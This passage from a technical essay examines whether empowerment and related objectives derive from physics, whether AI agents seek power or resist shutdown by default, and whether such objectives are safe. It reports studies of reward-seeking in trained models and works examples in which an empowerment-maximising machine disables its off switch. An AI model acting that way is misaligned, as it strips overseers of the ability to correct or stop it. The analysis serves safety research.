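| Empowerment | No | No | Only a conjecture about its physical origin |
| Curiosity | No | No | No |
| Maximum occupancy, maximum diffusion | No | No | No |

The formula for a causal entropic force needs the probabilities of paths, a horizon and a chosen strength. None of these would change if maximum entropy production (MEP) were false, and neither would the output of any simulation. Wissner-Gross and Freer cite MEP as a motive, but they also cite programs that had begun to beat people at Go by maximising the number of game states they could still reach. A programmer could adopt the objective for that reason alone. Their claim to a "potentially universal" model of adaptive behaviour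 would be weaker, because MEP is their main reason to expect the force in systems that nobody programmed. Natural selection, which they also mention, could at best produce the force in organisms. Some of the uses they propose, such as a definition of wealth based on causal entropy, don't depend on a law of nature. Proving MEP wouldn't resolve Kappen's objection that the force is zero in systems like the simulated ones.

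Empowerment came from communication theory in 2005, eight years before *Causal Entropic Forces*. Salge and colleagues call it "universal" in a mathematical sense, meaning that the formula applies to any agent and world that can be described with probabilities, so it still gives comparable values if the agent's body changes completely. They also hypothesise that organisms behave as if they were maximising empowerment, and they base this claim about nature on evolution.

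Curiosity rewards use predictions and observations. Advocates who claim these rewards are universal usually appeal to the free energy principle, so the relevant weakness is the doubtful status of that principle's Markov blankets.

Maximum diffusion rests on maximum caliber, and maximum occupancy rests on axioms about how to measure occupancy. Dewar tried to derive maximum entropy production (MEP) from path entropy, which is the reverse of the suspected dependence, and the errors were in the steps of his derivation. A refutation of MEP would bear on maximum caliber only if one could be validly derived from the other, and even then the constraints used in the derivation would be the first thing to doubt.

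### Path entropy and entropy production on a ring

The resemblance between MEP and the objectives comes largely from the word "entropy". A small example shows how little it guarantees. A particle moves around a ring of three states. At each step it goes clockwise with probability p or anticlockwise with probability q = 1 − p. Its path entropy per step is

−p ln p − q ln q,

and its entropy production per step, in units of Boltzmann's constant, is

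(p − q) ln(p/q).

The second formula compares the motion with its time reversal. *Hamiltonian dynamics, nanosystems, and nonequilibrium statistical mechanics* defines a "time-reversed entropy" as the average surprise of the reversed paths. On the ring it is −p ln q − q ln p per step. Subtracting the ordinary path entropy from it gives the entropy production.

| Probability of a clockwise step | Path entropy per step | Entropy production per step |
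|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 4.50 |

For a particle that steps forward with probability p and backward otherwise, path entropy is highest at p = 0.5, where the particle has no preferred direction and entropy production is at its minimum. Maximising entropy production instead drives p toward 1, where the path becomes completely predictable.

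Path entropy and entropy production can also rise together. Suppose the particle can also rest, and nine in ten of its moves are clockwise. If it moves on half of its steps instead of a tenth, path entropy rises from 0.36 to 0.86 and entropy production from 0.18 to 0.88. So whether increasing one raises or lowers the other depends on what the system can vary.

Identical paths can even produce different amounts of entropy. The ring formula assumes that the jump probabilities also determine how much the entropy of the surrounding heat bath changes, an assumption that *Entropy Production for Discrete-Time Markov Processes* (2022) states explicitly. Suppose a particle on a ring with p = 0.5 happens, very improbably, to jump clockwise nine times in ten over a long run. Its path looks just like one from the ring with p = 0.9, but no force pushed the particle and the bath has gained no entropy.

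Jack and Evans (2016), in *Absence of dissipation in trajectory ensembles biased by currents*, show that maximum caliber has a real problem with dissipation. They weight the trajectories of an equilibrium system so that a current flows, and find that the resulting ensemble lacks dissipation. Maximum-entropy assumptions about paths then have odd consequences, including apparent superfluid behaviour in a classical model of a sheared fluid, which ought to have friction. *Minimal constraints for Maximum Caliber analysis of dissipative steady state systems* (2019) replies that the method handles dissipation properly when given appropriate constraints. That seems a fair defence, but it means that information about dissipation has to come from the constraints.

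Near equilibrium, maximum caliber can even lead to the opposite of maximum entropy production. Hazoglou, Walther and colleagues (2015) use it to derive Prigogine's principle of *minimum* entropy production in *Maximum caliber is a general variational principle for nonequilibrium statistical mechanics*. They consider it an advantage that their method requires no notion of dissipation.

### From entropy production to a precursor of empowerment

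Salge and colleagues are more careful than the inheritance argument assumes, because they make their "proto-empowerment" conditional on someone deriving MEP. But even with that derivation, at least five steps would remain.

1. MEP concerns how fast a system produces entropy in its present or steady state. Someone would have to show that driven systems accept slower production now for the sake of more later. A grass fire doesn't spare the nearest fuel in order to burn longer.
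2. Entropy production would have to favour a variety of future paths. On the simple ring it does the reverse.
3. Variety would have to become control, which the random room lacked however varied its outcomes were.
4. Something has to count as an agent. Consider a motor that turns a wheel. If the motor is the agent, the wheel belongs to its world and the motor may have a good deal of empowerment over it. If motor and wheel together are the agent, turning the wheel no longer affects anything outside. The total entropy that the machine produces is the same either way, so MEP gives no reason to draw the boundary in one place and not the other.
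5. Matter produces entropy by what it does. Empowerment measures what an agent *could* do, including things it will never do.

Salge and colleagues partly acknowledge this, saying that the precursor would be less specific than empowerment and would lack the "bubble of autonomy" that surrounds a cognitive agent. In effect, this leaves control and the agent's boundary unexplained for now. Without them, the precursor is roughly a causal entropic force, which Wissner-Gross and Freer didn't derive from MEP either. So even a proof of MEP wouldn't be enough to give the precursor. This only slightly weakens the case for empowerment, because nothing else in Salge and colleagues' argument depends on MEP giving the precursor.

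### Kiefer's common foundation

The best case for a shared foundation is Kiefer's argument that empowerment, active inference and maximum occupancy are all versions of constrained maximum-entropy inference, which means choosing the most spread-out distribution that satisfies a constraint. This argument does not rely on maximum entropy production.

For empowerment, the argument starts from two ways of writing mutual information:

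I(A;O) = H(A) − H(A|O) = H(O) − H(O|A).

An empowered agent has varied actions that someone could infer from their results. Equivalently, it has varied observations that its actions determine. In the earlier lamp example, pressing all three buttons equally often gives an action entropy of 1.58 bits, but the colour of the lamp leaves 0.92 bits of doubt about which button the agent pressed. Using only the two reliable buttons is better, because it lowers the action entropy by 0.58 bits, to 1 bit, but removes all 0.92 bits of doubt.

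Active inference fits the pattern because variational free energy is an "energy" minus an entropy. Minimising it keeps beliefs as spread out as the evidence allows. Kiefer also points to a version of the theory that includes the entropy of the policy, in response to the objection that active inference agents always settle on one best action.

Maximum occupancy is harder to fit, since it seems to maximise entropy with no constraint. Kiefer notes that a negative weight β on the randomness of outcomes gives something close to empowerment. In the lamp example, with α = 1 and a horizon of one press, the agent uses the random button half the time at β = 1, a third of the time at β = 0 and a fifth of the time at β = −1. The distribution that achieves the channel capacity never uses it. The two objectives are evidently related but not equivalent.

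Kiefer also argues that maximum occupancy has a constraint hidden in its set-up. The simulated agents avoid death because it offers them no further entropy. Physically, though, death dissolves the boundary between an organism and its surroundings, which raises entropy, so an agent that counted all of that entropy ought to favour death. The simulated agents avoid it only because a modeller has already decided which variables are their actions. I think this is right, and it is the same weakness that the copied button exposed.

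If the objectives do share this foundation, they inherit the failings of inference rather than those of maximum entropy production. The failings of inference are milder but still matter.

The results of maximum caliber depend on the choice of variables and constraints. *Microcanonical ensemble out of equilibrium* (2025) observes that the method still lacks the foundations of its equilibrium counterpart, where physicists know which variables and constraints are relevant. Pachter and colleagues point out, however, that maximum caliber satisfies the axioms of John Shore and Rodney Johnson, which determine a unique way to update a distribution when new constraints arrive. *Variational and optimal control representations of conditioned and driven processes* (2015) also justifies the method, which it calls otherwise "ad hoc", by linking it to the probability theory of rare fluctuations.

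A justification for beliefs does not carry over to goals. Someone who knows nothing about a die should give each face a probability of one sixth, but it doesn't follow that they should want to roll it. A modeller uses Jaynes's maximum entropy rule to work out what to expect given some facts, whereas an empowerment maximiser uses similar mathematics to decide where to go. The axioms behind Jaynes's rule provide no reason to prefer empowerment to any other goal.

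Kiefer sometimes goes further and treats the shared form as physics. The paper refers to "the primary motivational force of entropy production" and suggests that all agents maximise occupancy on the longest timescale, because the universe as a whole tends toward equilibrium. A footnote sets aside the difference between thermodynamic and informational entropy as unimportant, but on the ring that difference is the whole problem. The tendency toward equilibrium is just the second law, which holds equally for a rock and for an agent that tries to close off all its options, so it can't explain why an agent would do one thing and not another.

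### What control costs

Research on the physical resources needed to control a system connects agency to physics more soundly. Its results limit what agents can do, whatever their goals.

Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, consider a controller that holds a noisy system in a steady state. If control stopped, the system's Shannon entropy would start to rise. They prove that the controller must gain information about the system at least as fast as that entropy would initially rise. This is because control has to remove the entropy that the system's own dynamics add, and an action can remove no more entropy than the information it carries about the system's state.

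Their simplest example is a bit that flips at random at a rate γ. To keep it at 0 for a fraction ρ of the time, a controller needs at least

(2ρ − 1) γ ln(ρ/(1 − ρ))

nats per unit of time. If the bit flips once a second on average, this comes to 0.34 nats a second for ρ = 0.7 and 1.76 for ρ = 0.9. The expression matches the ring's entropy production, with ρ in place of p, but here it is the information that a controller must acquire. The controller that needs the least information also makes mistakes on purpose. For ρ = 0.7, it flips a wrong bit at a rate of 2.33 per second and a correct one at 0.43, because never disturbing a correct bit would take more information than it saves.

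According to the Data Rate Theorem, an older result that Leighton and colleagues build on, a controller stabilising an unstable system needs information faster than the system amplifies small errors. For a 1-metre pole balanced upright, that is 3.1 nats, or about 4.5 bits, per second. The same amplification makes the upright position empowering, so an agent that holds itself at such a sensitive point to keep its options open needs a continuous supply of information. Keeping options open can also mean spreading a system more widely than it would spread by itself. In that case the lower bound on the information rate can be negative, and Leighton and colleagues give an example where the best control needs no information at all.

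Landauer's principle links information to energy, at a scale of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per reusable bit at room temperature. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) uses this scale as a benchmark for "empowerment per joule", the information an agent's actions can convey to its sensors divided by the expected energy use. The benchmark is about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule, far more than any current machine achieves.

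The ratio of information to energy depends heavily on which energy is counted. Suppose a robot uses no energy to stay still and 1 joule to make a perfectly detectable move. If it moves half the time, it conveys 2 bits per joule. If it moves one time in a thousand, it conveys 11, and the figure rises without limit as moves become rarer. But if the robot also uses 0.1 joules per step just by being switched on, the figure for one move in a thousand falls to 0.11. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore recommend reporting the idle energy separately. They also prove that an agent supplied with blank memory from outside can record any number of bits with almost no dissipation of its own, unless the accounts include preparing the memory. So even here, gaining a given amount of information does not correspond to producing a fixed amount of entropy.

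One might still hope that energy efficiency would single out one of the objectives. Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, give a reason to doubt it. In their model, an agent receives a symbol, its percept, and overwrites it with another, its action. The second law limits the average work it can extract per round to

H(A|M) − H(S|M),

in units of Landauer's energy per bit, where A is the action, S the percept and M the agent's memory. An agent gains work by turning predictable symbols into random ones. If its actions have no influence on later percepts, the most efficient agent predicts as well as its memory allows and acts at random.

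When actions do have an influence, these aims can conflict. In one small world, action 0 always brings percept 0, while action 1 brings 0 or 1 with equal probability. An agent must remember its last action to predict its percepts as well as possible. But a remembered action is no longer random to the agent, so the first term is zero and the agent extracts no work. An agent without memory extracts more, by an amount that depends on how often it chooses action 1. The table also shows the information that its actions convey to its percepts, which an agent pursuing effective empowerment would maximise.

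| How often the agent chooses action 1 | Action entropy (bits) | Information conveyed (bits) | Limit on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 0.87 | 0.308 | **0.272** |
| 40% | 0.97 | **0.322** | 0.249 |
| 50% | **1.00** | 0.311 | 0.189 |

Each column has its maximum, in bold, in a different row. An agent that extracted as much energy as the second law permits would not act as randomly, convey as much information or predict as well as it could. Fiderer and colleagues prove that in this world no agent with finite memory can extract work efficiently while also acting as randomly as possible or predicting as well as possible.

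## Whether such drives arise by default

Thermodynamics limits what an agent can do but doesn't give it a goal. Agents might still come to seek options or power without being told to, and people have argued for this from the physics of driven matter, from natural selection, from the usefulness of open options for almost any goal, and from the way developers train AI models. Only the physical argument uses the principle of maximum entropy production (MEP), so the other three would be unaffected if that principle were false.

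### Driven matter

Wissner-Gross and Freer's "potentially universal" model would make the drive a general property of matter, but this claim would lose its main support if the maximum entropy production principle were false.

The physicist Jeremy England has results that don't need MEP. In *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), England derived a lower limit on the entropy that a system must produce to copy itself:

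ΔS/k ≥ ln(g/δ).

Here g is the rate at which the system copies itself, δ is the rate at which copying spontaneously reverses, ΔS is the entropy that each copying adds to the system and its surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant. Suppose a molecule copies itself once an hour, and a copy reverts to its ingredients once every four years. Then g/δ is about 35,000, and each copying must produce entropy of at least 10.5 times k.

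England proved that fast, durable copying must produce a minimum amount of entropy, but not that producing entropy leads to copying. A molecule that gave off a thousand times the minimum heat would still satisfy his bound without copying itself any faster. An electric heater produces far more entropy than a bacterium without copying anything.

*Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* (England, 2015) takes up the harder problem of which form a driven system will take. One can write the relation behind it as

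p(A)/p(B) = [r(A)/r(B)] × [⟨exp(−Q/kT)⟩_B / ⟨exp(−Q/kT)⟩_A].

p(A) is the probability that the system changes from its present form into form A in a given time, and r(A) is the probability that it changes back when the driving runs in reverse. Q is the heat the system releases in changing to A, T is the temperature of the surroundings, and the angle brackets denote an average over the different ways of reaching each form.

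If reaching A always releases 5kT of heat, reaching B always releases 3kT, and the two are equally easy to reverse, A is 7.4 times as likely as B. In this sense, driven matter can "adapt" by dissipating heat. But if B is 100 times as easy to reverse as A, B becomes 13.5 times as likely. The average also gives most weight to the paths that release the least heat. Suppose half the paths to A release 10kT and half release nothing, while every path to B releases 1kT. With equal reversibility, B is then 1.36 times as likely as A, although paths to A release five times as much heat on average.

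The relation is sound, but it does not imply that systems generally favor dissipation. It also concerns heat the system has already released, not what the system could do next. If anything, a change that releases a lot of heat leaves the system with fewer options, because it is hard to return to the earlier state.

Effective accelerationism, a movement that favours the fastest possible technological growth, has nevertheless built a programme on this kind of physics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), a founding text by two writers using the names Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, describes a thermodynamic bias toward larger and smarter civilisations, which capture more free energy (energy that can do work), and urges people to go along with that bias. England's relation doesn't supply such a bias, since it compares particular outcomes and can be applied only when the reversibility of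 each is known. Even a real bias would not be a reason to help it along, just as the fact that rivers run downhill is not a reason against building dams.

### From organisms to trained machines

The evolutionary argument starts from the hypothesis that organisms behave as if they valued empowerment. If so, natural selection could explain why. An animal's ancestors faced unpredictable droughts, predators and rivals, and those with more options would often have left more offspring. A trained machine has no such ancestry. Its developers adjust its parameters to raise its score on tasks they choose, so training doesn't penalize a program for shutting down after each task unless doing so lowers its score.

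The two processes do share some mathematics. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation, which biologists use to track a trait from one generation to the next, also holds for a model in training. When a given output always shows the trait to the same degree, the equation is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where s is how strongly an output shows the trait, T is the average of s over the model's outputs, and ω is the factor by which a training step changes each output's probability. If 20 per cent of a model's outputs show some trait and a training step makes each of them 1.2 times as probable, the covariance is 0.04 and the trait's share rises to 24 per cent. The trait doesn't have to cause the higher score. It only has to occur more often in the outputs that training favours.

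Keeping options open would spread in a trained model only if it went along with a high score in that model's own training. The evolutionary argument can't establish this with evidence about fish or chimpanzees. A model that learns only to answer arithmetic questions may have no options to keep open. In a small simulation, Soubki and colleagues confirm that a trait can't increase if it never shows in the model's outputs, however well it would have matched the reward. The analogy with evolution might still be a good reason to look for the drive in machines trained to survive in varied, dangerous worlds.

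### Why most goals favour open options

An agent may keep its options open because they help it get something else, without valuing them for their own sake. Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as money or staying alive, serve so many ends that many different agents will pursue them. This claim requires no assumption about physics except that some choices leave more possibilities open than others.

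The best-known formal version comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the maximum total discounted reward an agent could collect from state s onward, R(s) is the reward for being in s, γ is the discount factor, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

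Power in this sense resembles empowerment, but it measures expected success rather than information. In the earlier example, power is therefore higher in the state with three slightly unreliable outcomes than in the state with two reliable ones, whereas empowerment is lower.

Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its permutations, which assign the same rewards to different states, so that their argument doesn't rely on any particular distribution of rewards. In a simplified version of their example, an agent can shut down, enter a room on the left with one resting place, or enter a room on the right with two. Shutdown also counts as a resting place, which makes four. The agent can't come back, and it is patient, so it goes to the resting place with the highest reward and stays there. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four places in 24 ways. Whatever the rewards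 are, going right is best in 12 of them, going left in 6 and shutting down in 6.

The general theorem compares two actions in a world with finitely many states. Suppose the futures available after the first action include a copy of those available after the second, with the states renamed, and no third action leads to either set. Then the first action is optimal for at least as many permutations of a given reward function as the second. Shutdown leads to only one future, in which nothing changes, and any room where the agent can stay put offers an equivalent future. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, and conjecture that very patient ones tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

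Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the assumption that an agent adds up rewards over time. The agent maximises expected utility and can have any preferences over a finite set of at least three final outcomes. Tarsney represents ignorance of the agent's goals with a random utility function. The probabilities must be symmetric, so that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes does not change them, and regular, so that they rule out no range of utilities in advance. Tarsney finds that power is a convergent goal under these conditions, in several senses of "power".

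However, Tarsney also proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options. Suppose there are five possible outcomes. One option lets the agent choose reliably between two of them. The other lets it choose among the remaining three, but it gets its choice only 80 per cent of the time and each of the other two 10 per cent. If one outcome is far better than the rest, which are all about equally good, the agent prefers the wider choice in three cases out of five, because the best outcome is among those three that often. If instead one outcome is far worse than the rest, the agent prefers the reliable choice in at least three cases out of five, because whenever the worst outcome is among the three, the wider choice carries at least a 10 per cent risk of it. Without knowing which kind of goals the agent has, we can't say which option it will tend to take.

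The prediction is stronger when one option gives an agent almost complete control. If an agent valued one of 100 outcomes far more than the rest, and could either secure any of the 100 with near certainty or choose between only two of them, it would take the wider choice in 98 cases out of 100. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be most informative about agents that have a real chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Few agents have had that chance, so the argument is weakest for the behaviour that researchers can most easily observe.

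### From useful to pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power helps with many goals but denies that much follows from this. An agent has several goals at once, and may refuse to serve one at the expense of another. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, even if he could get away with it. Fears of catastrophe require the much stronger claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues' theorems concern avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, and an agent could want to do both in order to save whales.

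Thorstad also objects to the counting argument. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland has ten resting places and the rooms still have three, the best place is in Dreamland for 10 out of 13 permutations, or 77 per cent, whereas shutting down was best for only 25 per cent. If the theorem predicts behaviour, designers can easily make agents harmless this way. But if a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

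The copied button caused the same problem for maximum occupancy, and a modeller can apply the same fix here by counting only differences that matter to the agent. But that requires information about the agent's goals, and the theorem was appealing because it seemed to need none.

Turner and colleagues show that most rearrangements of an agent's rewards would make it avoid shutdown. The most damaging objection is Thorstad's, that this doesn't show how likely a real agent is to avoid shutdown, because agents don't get their values by random rearrangement. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 wasn't lucky to avoid having the opposite values, and adding blackmail and murder to his options doesn't make him more likely to harm her. The objection also applies to Tarsney's symmetric probabilities, since people who have trained an agent know something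 about its goals.

Thorstad argues that capable systems learn human values well enough to avoid extreme mistakes, partly because GPT-4o replied that it would not give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. That reply is weak evidence about what an agent would do with real tools and a strong incentive. Tarsney is unsure of a further premise, that unwanted tendencies are hard to train out. The theorems give a reason to expect that a capable agent with unknown goals will keep its options open, and this reason is stronger when training does less to settle those goals.

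### Universal AI and a tighter bound

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make the bolder claim that an ideally intelligent agent seeks empowerment for its own sake and not merely as a means. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, which considers every computable environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Self-AIXI approximates AIXI by learning to predict its own actions instead of searching through every plan.

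The argument rests on an equation. In simplified notation,

variational empowerment = I(actions; future) − KL(π* ‖ ζ).

Self-AIXI is an agent that predicts its own actions. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that the divergence between the optimal policy and this prediction shrinks to zero as the agent learns. They conclude that the agent maximises empowerment, which is measured by the mutual information between a sequence of actions and what follows.

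A divergence is never negative, so variational empowerment is a lower bound on the mutual information, and shrinking the divergence only tightens the bound. Suppose that an agent's actions carry 0.5 bits about the future from where it stands, and the divergence is 0.4 bits. The bound is then 0.1 bits. If learning reduces the divergence to zero, the bound rises to 0.5 bits, but the agent has no more control than before. To show that the agent seeks empowerment, Hayashi and Takahashi would have to show that it moves to places where the mutual information is larger, which a shrinking divergence does not establish.

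An agent can lose empowerment as it improves. If the only reward is for standing at a charger at the closed end of a corridor, Self-AIXI should learn to go there and stay. As its policy approaches the optimal one, its actions affect less and less.

Another problem with the derivation is that Hayashi and Takahashi split the formula in two by replacing the probability of the actions *given what followed* with the probability that the policy would choose them. These probabilities differ whenever actions have visible effects. If an agent presses the left and right buttons equally often, and only the left one lights a red lamp, the probability that it pressed left is 50 per cent, but rises to 100 per cent for anyone who sees the lamp light up. Mutual information measures this change, and for a horizon of one action the substitution makes the mutual information zero.

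Hayashi and Takahashi rightly say that an agent with a drive for empowerment would prefer a region of high control to one of low control if both gave the same reward. However, Self-AIXI's objective contains expected reward and the divergence from the optimal policy, but no bonus for mutual information. AIXI may well seek control when control leads to reward, but that is another case of instrumental convergence, subject to the same conditions.

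### What training selects

The argument from training is the most testable. In reinforcement learning, a language model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward may not explicitly include keeping options open, but Soubki and colleagues show how training can also produce traits that the reward doesn't specify.

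Researchers trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a suggested answer for each question. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Across training runs, the suggestion was right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, so deferring to it sometimes increased the reward. Every five training steps, the researchers gave the model wrong suggestions and measured how much these shifted its answers. The Price equation, applied step by step, closely accounted for the changes in this effect. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though only for deference to suggested answers in a small model.

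Researchers at several AI organisations have begun to study the pressures behind such changes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards. If 1,000 training steps cover 100 kinds of task equally, a habit that helps with only one kind can be reinforced about 10 times, while a strategy that helps with all of them can be reinforced 1,000 times. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result in a toy model, where enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it was very unlikely at the start.

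Keeping options open might be another strategy of this kind. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* asserts that agents trained across many environments will be under strong pressure to accumulate resources and preserve themselves. This pressure exists in environments where resources carry over from one step to the next and agents that hoard them score better, but not where every task starts with the same tools and ends when the agent gives its answer.

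The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test that uses invented documents to teach a model that its grader and another authority want different things, then checks which one the model follows. In OpenAI's o3, versions from later in training followed the grader more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the test to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on one model, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers. Training can also spread traits that developers want. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning aimed at beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training.

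The argument from training supports only the claim that a drive to keep options open will spread if some outputs already show it and those outputs score better. Deference to hints and reward-seeking are not drives of this kind, so these experiments leave open how often both conditions hold.

### Empowerment measured in language-model agents

One way to look for the drive would be to measure empowerment in agents that nobody designed to seek it. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, whose work first appeared in 2025, measured effective empowerment, the information that an agent's actual choices convey about later states:

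ℰ = average over visited states s of I(a; s* | s).

Here a is the agent's next action and s* is a state some random number of steps later, with near states more likely than distant ones. Counting states directly fails with text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state but would be counted as two. Song and colleagues trained a network to turn descriptions into short lists of numbers and to score how well each later state fits what came before. Their estimate was the score based on the present state and the action, minus the score based on the present state alone. In small grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with directly calculated values.

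Agents that performed better usually had more empowerment. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason step by step, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle. On airline customer-service tasks, three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model had empowerment of 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74, and their success rose in the same order. In WebArena, a set of imitation websites, empowerment's correlation with reward was 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the four sites. There was no clear relation on the shopping site, and the correlation over all the data was only 0.39.

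The exceptions show that the empowerment score measures how much a model's actions determine what it sees next, even when that influence is useless. One model had high empowerment on the imitation Reddit but did badly at its tasks because it left the test for real websites in 40 per cent of its runs. On retail customer-service tasks, the smaller models had higher empowerment because they invented many invalid commands and got back many different error messages.

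Song and colleagues also built a version of a shop's administration site in which the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could do its work. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 tasks. Typing valid credentials had an average empowerment of 0.27 bits and typing invalid ones −0.09. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure reflects error in the estimate. The difference came mainly from the password, as one might expect, since a correct username with a wrong password doesn't grant access. A monitor could use such jumps to detect when an agent gains access to something important, without a list of every kind of access.

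The agents logged in because their tasks required it, so none of this shows that they wanted access. Song and colleagues say that high empowerment need not mean power-seeking. The measure also depends on the variety of goals in the experiment. An agent that always received the same goal and took the same best action would score zero, however much power it was gathering, because its choices would convey no information.

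A test for the drive would have to separate access from success. Researchers could give an agent two equally quick and reliable ways to finish a task, one of which also leaves it with a password it doesn't need. They would then count how often the agent chooses the way that gives it the password. Repeating the test on the same model before and after reinforcement learning would show whether training had created the preference. Song and colleagues' models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the test would also need newer agents, which can plan much further ahead.

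## Whether such objectives are safe

Designers can also deliberately give a machine a drive to keep options open, and some researchers recommend a version of this drive on safety grounds. One tempting argument for its safety is that the drive follows from a law of nature, and whatever follows from a law of nature is benign. Effective accelerationists come close to this argument when they urge people to go along with a supposed thermodynamic bias toward growth.

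The first premise lacks support, since nobody has derived any of the objectives from maximum entropy production (MEP) or proved MEP itself. Even if somebody did both, the second premise would still be false. A forest fire produces entropy very quickly, and it burns down houses. Everything that happens obeys the laws of physics, including both smallpox and the vaccine that wiped it out, so agreement with those laws can't separate harmful behaviour from harmless behaviour.

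Whether an objective is safe depends on what a machine does when it pursues that objective, given its abilities and the people around it. This can't be inferred from whether the objective has a basis in physics. For example, no law of nature sets a thermostat's target at 20 degrees, but thermostats are safe enough.

### The off switch

Suppose a machine can bring about four distinguishable outcomes while it is on and only one while it is off. Its empowerment, the most information its actions could send to its sensors, is log₂ 4 = 2 bits when it is on and log₂ 1 = 0 bits when it is off. A machine that maximises its own empowerment therefore has a reason to stay on, even though nobody programmed it to preserve itself.

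An agent that maximizes empowerment also has a reason to disable its off switch before anyone tries to use it. If there is a one in ten chance that a person will turn the agent off before its actions take effect, its empowerment is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 bits, and disabling the switch raises this to 2 bits.

If the machine maximises the *person's* empowerment, it has a reason to keep the switch working. A working switch lets the person choose whether the machine is on or off and see the result, which gives them 1 bit of influence, and they would have none without it.

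That reason can be outweighed once the machine does something useful. If the person can give it any of four commands, they have 2 bits of empowerment, and the switch adds a fifth option, raising this to 2.32 bits. Turning the machine off is permanent and leaves the person with no influence through it. If the machine adds up the person's empowerment over all future steps, with a discount factor of 0.99, the total without a switch is 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200 bits. With a switch, the total is lower than this if the person has more than about a 1 in 600 chance of using it at each step. The machine can then raise the total by disabling the switch, because the objective rewards the person's ability to turn it off but not their use of that ability.

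Curiosity can also give a machine a reason to avoid shutdown. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) cites experiments in which curiosity-driven agents avoided dying in video games. Death only sent them back to the beginning, but the beginning had become too familiar. The paper also discusses an AI that seeks its own shutdown. The AI's surroundings would be arranged so that any ability that could gain it dangerous power would let it reach the off switch first.

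### Three kinds of empowerment

In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed that robots could use empowerment to get some of the effects of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws without having to understand words like "harm". Their proposal uses three quantities, in which A and S are the robot's actions and sensors, and Aₕ and Sₕ are the person's.

| Quantity | Formula | What it is meant to encourage |
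|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | max I(Aₕ; Sₕ) | Protecting the person |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | max I(Aₕ; S) | Staying within the person's influence and responding reliably |
| Robot empowerment | max I(A; S) | Self-preservation |

In one simulation, a safety mechanism turned the robot off whenever it came too close to a person. The robot's own empowerment was zero inside this shutdown zone, so a robot that maximised only its own empowerment would keep away from the person who could stop it. Transfer empowerment was slightly higher at the zone's edge, where the person could stop the robot or release it by moving. Salge and Polani point out that control over a shared variable, such as the robot's position, is limited, so if one party has all of it, the other has none.

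In another simulation, a laser blocked the person's way but couldn't hurt the robot. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam and let the person past, but only if the person was close enough to use the gap. Salge and Polani also describe a computer-game companion that acted on a weighted sum of several kinds of empowerment. It saved itself first and then killed the enemies that threatened the player. This breaks Asimov's order of priorities, but the player could survive a minor injury and was better off with a living companion.

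They don't present these quantities as a complete account of ethical behaviour, and they identify two choices that matter a great deal. One is how far ahead the robot looks. With a horizon of only ten seconds, it would treat a seat belt only as a loss of freedom. The other is how the person's senses are modelled, because this determines which of their abilities the robot protects.

### Power as the ability to reach goals

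Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power by the goals they could attain:

W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ.

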